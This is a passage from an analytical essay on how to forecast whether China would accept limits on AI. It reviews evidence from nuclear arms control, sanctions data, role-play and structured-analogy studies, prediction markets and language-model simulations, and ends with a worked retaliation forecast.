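Two months before the Shenzhen meeting, Zhao (2026) wrote in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that there was "little foreseeable prospect" of immediate arms control agreements, and so far he has been right. Zhao, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, attributes much of the problem to differences in how the two countries perceive each other. Each regards its own weapons as a response to the other's. Chinese analysts believe the United States is preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, while American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it is losing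 a conventional war.

McGuire and Zhao are both pessimistic about agreements, but their explanations have different implications for policy. McGuire thinks more pressure would eventually make China willing to negotiate about AI. If Zhao's account of nuclear weapons also applies to AI, Beijing might see that pressure as further proof of American aggression.

The nuclear record is good evidence that China won't sign a binding limit on AI soon, especially while it is behind. It is weaker evidence about what Beijing would do if it began to fear losing control of AI. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm China even if no rival intended it to, which would give Beijing a reason to cooperate that doesn't apply to American missiles.

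### A dispute over earlier forecasts

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, accuses people worried about AI risk of underestimating China. It quotes Connor Leahy, a prominent critic of the AI race, who said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. Another forecaster had written that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete with the United States on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Then Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released models that rivalled American ones.

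The post's author notes that the errors all leaned in one direction and suspects that people had based their support for a pause on them. A pause is easier to argue for if only Western companies need to stop, so wishful thinking may explain the errors. But the author chose most of these quotations because they turned out to be wrong, and listed only a couple of examples of better judgement, so the collection can't show how often the community was wrong or whether its errors usually favoured a pause.

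Some of the people quoted objected. Leahy replied that only American companies were driving the race when he spoke two years earlier, and that he had since changed his assessment. Another said the post had misread him. He had only pointed out that an American government commission gave no evidence for its claim that China was racing towards AGI, and he still didn't think DeepSeek's success showed that the Chinese state was racing. When the author asked what would show that, he suggested a dramatic step such as concentrating large amounts of computing power in state-run projects. The author replied that China had caught up, regardless of what people called it.

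Other commenters defended the original reasoning. One argued that China was unlikely to be the first to build unsafe AGI because it still lacked computing power and the Communist Party still valued stability and control. Another agreed that people had been wrong to think China was too far behind to matter, but said the claim that China would not follow a Western pause was the author's own theory.

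That last objection matters most for forecasts about AI restrictions. DeepSeek's models showed what Chinese engineers could do with limited computing power, but not whether Chinese leaders would accept a limit that also bound the United States. The author eventually conceded that whether China was ready to pause was "not entirely knowable."

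## Forecasting methods tested on the decisions of rivals

Speeches and surveys don't show whether China would accept a limit on AI, so forecasters have to use other methods, such as asking an expert, imagining themselves in the Chinese government's position, or looking up what happened in similar cases. Researchers have tested several such methods on real disputes to measure how often they give the right answer. None of these disputes concerned AI, and only one was between governments.

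### Guessing the outcome of disguised disputes

Most of the evidence comes from two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. They described real disputes in a page or two, disguised most of them, and listed three to six decisions the parties might have made. Participants then chose the decision they thought most likely. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) combined the results for eight disputes, including a nurses' pay claim, a hostile takeover of a telephone company, and a 1975 quarrel over a dam that Syria had built on the Euphrates, upstream of Iraq. Someone choosing at random would have been right 28 percent of the time.

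Students who relied on their own judgement were right 31 percent of the time. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports that, on the same eight disputes, specialists in fields such as conflict management who used no particular method were right 32 percent of the time.

Twenty-three game theorists made 101 forecasts and got 31 percent right. Those with less than five years' experience did slightly better than the others. When Green surveyed 77 people with an interest in conflicts, their typical guess was that game theorists would get half of the answers right.

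Game theorists had done better in an earlier study. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, reported that they were right 37 percent of the time across six situations, compared with 28 percent for people using unaided judgement. But nearly all of that advantage came from one situation, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its products. The company's customers took no part, so the game theorists had no rival's reaction to predict. Without that situation, the figures were 28 and 27 percent.

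There is no sign that the game theorists built formal models, so these results don't show that such models fail. Only 21 of the 558 people Green first contacted sent in forecasts, and ten of those who declined said that game theory didn't suit the problems or that they needed more information. A model such as Gan's, which sets out what each side would gain from a pause, remains untested as a forecasting tool.

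Forecasters are also often advised to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked people to do this when forecasting decisions in nine disputes. Students at a naval postgraduate school were right 31 percent of the time and second-year undergraduates 33 percent, again close to chance. An analyst who tries to think like Xi Jinping may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate. The experiment doesn't show why the forecasts were poor, but one possibility is mirror imaging, the assumption that others think as we do.

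### Making experts list their analogies

Experts already reason from past cases, but Green and Armstrong suspected that experts stop looking once they find a case that supports their forecast. For example, when American regulators approved an oil refinery in Maine, they relied on a comparison with the British port of Milford Haven, which had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. A tanker later ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

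People can also know about relevant cases and fail to use them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a school curriculum, and its members predicted they would need 18 to 30 months. He then asked the most experienced member about similar projects. The man recalled that about 40 percent of the teams had given up and the others had all taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

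Green and Armstrong's method, called structured analogies, makes experts search more widely:

1. An organiser writes a short, neutral description of the dispute and lists the possible outcomes.
2. The organiser recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible.
4. The expert notes how each case resembles the dispute and differs from it, scores the similarity from 0 to 10, and says which outcome on the list the case points to.
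5. The organiser takes the outcome of each expert's highest-scoring case as that expert's forecast.

These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time. The fifth step matters because experts sometimes ignored their own evidence. In the 22 cases where experts' own predictions contradicted their analogies, they were right 25 percent of the time, when the mechanical rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. Discussing the problem with colleagues did not affect accuracy.

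Experts who could think of at least two similar cases, and who had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60 percent of the time, but that figure rests on only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong also didn't assign people to methods at random, so those who produced several analogies may have been better forecasters anyway. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) found in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* that structured analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 percent over unaided judgement. But the forecasts in that study were about the impact of events such as epidemics, not what an opponent would decide.

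Applied to AI, the method would stop an expert from predicting Chinese cheating from the Biological Weapons Convention alone, because the expert would also have to consider cases such as the nuclear test moratorium and the naval treaty of 1922. Experts could still let hope influence their scores, since they know how each case ended and can rate the encouraging ones as more similar. To guard against this, a second group could score the similarity from descriptions that leave out the endings.

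### Acting out the dispute

In simulated interaction, people play the parties and negotiate with one another. Green ran it as follows:

1. Each participant reads about a single role and adopts it before reading about the dispute.
2. The participants form groups with one person in each role. The nurses' dispute needed two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator.
3. Each group meets in character. The players can improvise and talk privately, and they continue until they reach a decision or run out of time, usually within an hour.
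4. The players record what their group decided and match it to an outcome on the list.
5. The organiser repeats the exercise with new groups and takes the commonest decision as the forecast.

Across the eight disputes, 62 percent of the groups reached the listed decision that best matched the real one. The groups' most common decision was right in seven of the eight disputes, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for each method.

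| Dispute | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Other experts' judgement | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Athletes demand 55 percent of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 57 | 60 |
| Manufacturer offers a supermarket chain a new sales plan | 33 | 15 | 23 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
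| Hostile takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Manufacturer considers costly new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 36 | 38 | 59 |
| Employee contests the grading of her job | 25 | 35 | 43 | 31 | 36 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 50 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses threaten more strikes over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 73 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 32 | 46 | 62 |

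Acting out a conflict may forecast decisions better than imagining it, because each party's decision depends on what the others do. A person thinking alone has to work out every reply, whereas a group discovers the replies as its members respond to each other. For example, a player who plans to hold out for more money may find that the other side walks away.

Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 256 attempts. But eight disputes are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample, getting seven of the eight right would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47 percent to almost 100 percent.

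Role-playing had much less of an advantage in the only dispute between governments. Nine of ten role-playing groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more water, but so did six of eight game theorists and 11 of 12 experts using analogies. These differences are too small to show that any of the three methods is better at predicting what governments will do.

The researchers drew up most of the lists of possible decisions after the disputes had ended, which made it easier to include something close to the actual decision. Even so, in three of the eight disputes, most of the five raters thought no option fully matched it. Someone forecasting China's response to a chip rule has to write the list before China decides. Few people would have thought to list a licence requirement for exporting humanoid robots, which China announced two weeks after the American rule of November 2026. A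 Chinese decision can also involve several ministries over many months, and it is unclear whether students could reproduce that in an hour.

The evidence also comes from a few closely connected researchers. In *Assessing Game Theory*, Armstrong (2002) explains that he told Green the journal would accept Green's first paper. Green had graded his own study against 32 forecasting principles that Armstrong had published, and reported that it did well on 28 and poorly on three. Armstrong agreed with the grades. He had also written the descriptions of some of the disputes, and he later became Green's co-author. None of this suggests the work is bad, but replications by researchers with no stake in role-playing would be stronger evidence than further studies by the same pair.

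### Counting what happened after past sanctions

A forecaster can start from a base rate in a large collection of cases instead of relying on a few similar ones. Economic sanctions are the obvious source for AI restrictions, but many collections leave out cases in which the threat of sanctions was enough to make the target give in.

Suppose one country threatens 100 others with sanctions. Sixty give in immediately. The other 40 refuse, so the country imposes sanctions on them, and ten of them then give in. A researcher who studies only the sanctions that were imposed will find a success rate of 25 percent, although 70 of the 100 countries gave in.

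Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that this has misled researchers. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would eventually concede is better off conceding before they start. The sanctions that go ahead therefore tend to involve the most stubborn targets. Drezner tested this on 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, workers' rights or environmental rules. Official procedures in these areas make threats public, so researchers can count them.

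The targets made significant concessions in 66.7 percent of the cases that ended with a threat, compared with 41.7 percent of those in which the United States imposed sanctions. Counting only imposed sanctions would miss 90 of the 115 successes. The difference in success rates was largest for workers' rights, where threats alone worked 58 percent of the time and imposed sanctions failed in all seven cases.

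Threats over security are harder to count because governments often make them in private. Only five of the 116 cases in the standard collection that Drezner criticised ended with a threat. Chip controls are closer to security disputes than to disputes over fishing rules, so the missing threats are a problem for AI forecasts too.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a larger dataset, known as TIES, which has 1,412 cases from that period. Of these, 567 involved only a threat. Analysts could take very different starting estimates from this data, because the success rate depends on how they define success and which cases they include. The rate is 27 percent if success means that the target gave way at least partly, 41 percent if negotiated settlements also count, and 56 percent if analysts then also leave out the cases with no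 known outcome.

Under the middle definition, 262 of the 576 successes came before sanctions began and 314 came afterwards. The success rate was 46 percent for threat-only cases and 37 percent for the 845 cases in which sanctions went ahead. Threats still do better, but by nine points rather than the 25 Drezner found. TIES covers many more countries and subjects, which may explain the smaller gap.

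Forecasters can adjust these rates to fit a particular case. The data published with *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* indicate that threats work better when the threatened sanctions would cost the target more. In TIES, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51 percent of the time on the strictest definition of success, compared with 31 percent for sanctions by one country. Recruiting allies may not explain the difference, since countries may be more willing to join sanctions that already look likely to work.

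Chip controls also may not belong in the TIES collection, which counts export controls when one country uses them to change another's policies. The controls on China work mainly by denying it chips, and China can't end them by meeting a stated demand, so it is unclear what success would mean. Salib and Goldstein's proposed threat to throttle Chinese AI unless Beijing agrees to a pause would fit the definition much better.

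TIES is also limited for this purpose because it records whether a target gave way but not whether it retaliated. China was the target in only about 45 cases, all of which began before it built its present system of mineral controls. The cases are also not all independent, since 71 of those from 2000 to 2005 came from a single American campaign to protect Americans from prosecution by the International Criminal Court.

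### Tournaments, markets and questions that begin with "if"

In a forecasting tournament, many people estimate the probability that events will happen by a deadline, and the organisers score them afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event occurs, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 and a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.64, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

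Green and Armstrong cite a 1999 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which 20 experts on foreign policy did no better than chance. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later led a team in a tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that brief training in probability and working in teams both made forecasts more accurate. The tournament's questions usually had answers within months, so its results are weaker evidence of whether forecasters could predict if a rival would keep to an AI agreement for ten years.

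Prediction markets produce forecasts by letting people bet. If a contract pays $1 if China extends a truce and nothing otherwise, a price of 60 cents implies roughly a 60 percent chance of an extension. People can also bet on what would happen if another event happened first, with all bets refunded if it doesn't. Such bets could be used to forecast whether China would slow down if the United States did, but the forecasts can mislead even when the bettors are right.

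Suppose, with invented numbers, that private talks between Washington and Beijing are equally likely to go well or badly. If they go well, the United States has a 40 percent chance of slowing down, and China has a 60 percent chance of following if it does. If they go badly, those chances fall to 5 percent and 10 percent. The United States therefore slows down mostly when the talks have gone well, so the correct market price for "China follows if America slows" is 54 cents. But if the president decided to slow down however the talks went, the chance that China would follow would be only 35 percent. The president needs this lower figure to judge the effect of slowing down, because the market price also reflects the circumstances in which America would choose to do so.

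Ordinary questions with near deadlines avoid this problem. For example, forecasters in early December 2026 could estimate whether China would extend the trade truce beyond January 10, whether it would let its ban on gallium exports return on January 27, and whether it would approve imports of Nvidia's H200 chip by the spring. The answers would not show whether China would accept a pause, but a forecaster who scored well on 30 such questions would deserve more attention on that harder question than one with no record.

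### Crisis simulations with real officials and experts

Governments have long used another kind of role-playing, the crisis simulation, which usually brings senior people together for a single run to explore what might go wrong. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes one he helped organise in the 2010s with Chinese and American participants and funding from the US military.

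The scenario was a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was alarmed because it thought the carrier was now harder to hit and in an ideal position to launch attacks.

An American slowdown in AI could cause the same kind of misunderstanding. If American companies stopped releasing their best models for a year, American officials might see this as restraint, while Chinese officials might suspect that the models had gone to the Pentagon. An American analyst working alone could easily miss that suspicion, as the American team did with the carrier.

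Swaine's example shows that such a misreading can happen, but a single run can't show how often it would. Simulated interaction produces forecasts by repeating the exercise and counting the outcomes. An AI exercise could combine the two approaches by giving the same scenario to 20 groups and having the American side offer to relax its chip controls in half of them. The organisers could then count how often the Chinese players accepted pacing with and without the offer. The Chinese roles should go to people who know how Chinese ministries work, because otherwise the exercise may only show how Americans expect China to behave.

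Forecasts that surprise officials are the most useful but also the easiest to dismiss. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* reports that high-ranking American officers acted out the bombing of North Vietnam during the war and found that not bombing would achieve more than either limited or full-scale bombing. The administration ignored them. Green describes a New Zealand electricity company whose executives played its competitors before a new market opened. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the company disregarded the exercise, but its results turned out to be right. People who like role-playing have reason to remember such stories, and nobody can check what would have happened in Vietnam without the bombing.

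### Language models as forecasters and stand-ins

Language models could greatly reduce the people and time that several of these methods require. A model can list analogies, estimate probabilities, or play a Chinese trade official in a simulated negotiation. Green needed 110 people to simulate the nurses' dispute 22 times, while a computer could run a similar exercise thousands of times in a day.

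The first difficulty is finding a fair test, which needs events that happened after the model's training data ends and a model that cannot search for later reports. Green's disputes would be a poor test because the descriptions and results have been on the internet for about 20 years, and a model may have learned the answers during training. A question about China's rare-earth controls of 2025 has the same flaw if the training data includes news from 2026. The test should also compare the model with chance, human forecasters and human role-players on the same questions.

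Running a model many times reduces random error but not the model's bias. Suppose China would retaliate in 30 percent of cases like the one in question, but a model playing China retaliates in 70 percent of its runs. Ten runs might produce anywhere from five to nine retaliations, while ten thousand would produce very nearly 7,000, a precise estimate that is still 40 percentage points too high. Groups of human players can also share a bias, but their members at least differ in background and temperament.

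There are reasons to expect bias when a model plays Chinese leaders. It learns about them mainly from published material, which includes many official statements and very few minutes of private meetings. It may therefore simulate a government that acts the way its commerce ministry talks in public. In November 2026, such a model might have carried out the ministry's threat of countermeasures, whereas the Chinese government extended its suspension of the minerals ban a week later. Developers also train models to be helpful and cautious, which could instead make a simulated leader too willing to compromise.

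Forecasters can partly check a simulation by giving the same roles to models from American and Chinese companies. If the models behave differently, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since they may have been trained on much of the same text, and some Chinese models were trained on the outputs of American ones. Until a model has a good record on fair tests, it is safer to use its simulations to identify possible responses than to estimate how likely they are. A model that suggested licences for humanoid robots would have been useful even if it could not estimate their likelihood.

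### A worked forecast

This example combines the methods, using the American rule of November 16, 2026 on rented chips. The historical facts are real, but the results from experts and role-players and the percentages used for updating are invented.

The question is whether China will retaliate against the rule between December 6, 2026 and January 27, 2027, when its suspension of the gallium ban ends. Because Beijing often denies that it is retaliating, the organisers name three China specialists in advance to judge its motives. A measure counts if at least two of them decide that it was mainly a response to the rule. The robot licences of November 30 don't count, because they came before this period.

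TIES doesn't record retaliation, so China's responses to six earlier American measures are a better guide to the base rate, though the list isn't complete. China retaliated within about ten weeks of four of them: the chip controls of December 2024 and three measures in September 2025. It apparently did not do so after the controls of October 2022 or the guidance of May 2026. The three September measures belonged to one dispute, and counting them once gives a base rate of two in four, or 50 percent.

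By December 5, 19 days had passed without clear retaliation, whereas China answered each of the September 2025 measures within ten days. If 60 percent of the retaliation that comes within ten weeks comes in the first 19 days, then of 100 similar cases, 50 would never lead to retaliation, 30 would already have done so and 20 would still be to come. The chance of retaliation therefore falls to 20 out of the 70 cases without retaliation so far, or 29 percent. China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, which raises the estimate to 34 percent if the ratio from the earlier invented example applies. In that example, rivals who meant to retaliate made threats slightly more often than those who didn't.

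In a forecast by **structured analogies**, five experts independently list similar cases. Two rate the affiliates rule of September 2025, which led to retaliation, as the closest. The other three choose the guidance of May 2026, which didn't. The forecast is therefore a 40 percent chance of retaliation.

In a **simulated interaction**, twelve groups act out the weeks up to January 27. Players represent the Chinese commerce ministry, Xi's office, a Chinese AI company, the White House and the US Commerce Department. The simulation ends in retaliation in three of the twelve groups (25 percent).

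The organisers decided beforehand to combine the forecasts by taking a simple average, so that nobody could later give more weight to the answer they preferred. The average of 34, 40 and 25 percent is 33 percent.

Some of the choices affect the forecast more than others. It would have been 26 percent if one of the two experts who expected retaliation had picked a different case, and 39 percent if the organisers had counted the September 2025 measures separately. The three estimates also aren't fully independent, because the experts and the players know about the same past events, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

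The forecast's Brier score will be 0.45 if China retaliates and 0.11 if it doesn't. Neither score would show whether the method works, because that would take many such forecasts, but an official can still use this one. Suppose that preparing for retaliation, perhaps by stockpiling minerals and finding other suppliers, would cost $1 billion and save $5 billion if China retaliated. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is above 20 percent. All three versions of the forecast are above that, so the official can act without settling whether the chance is 26 or 39 percent.
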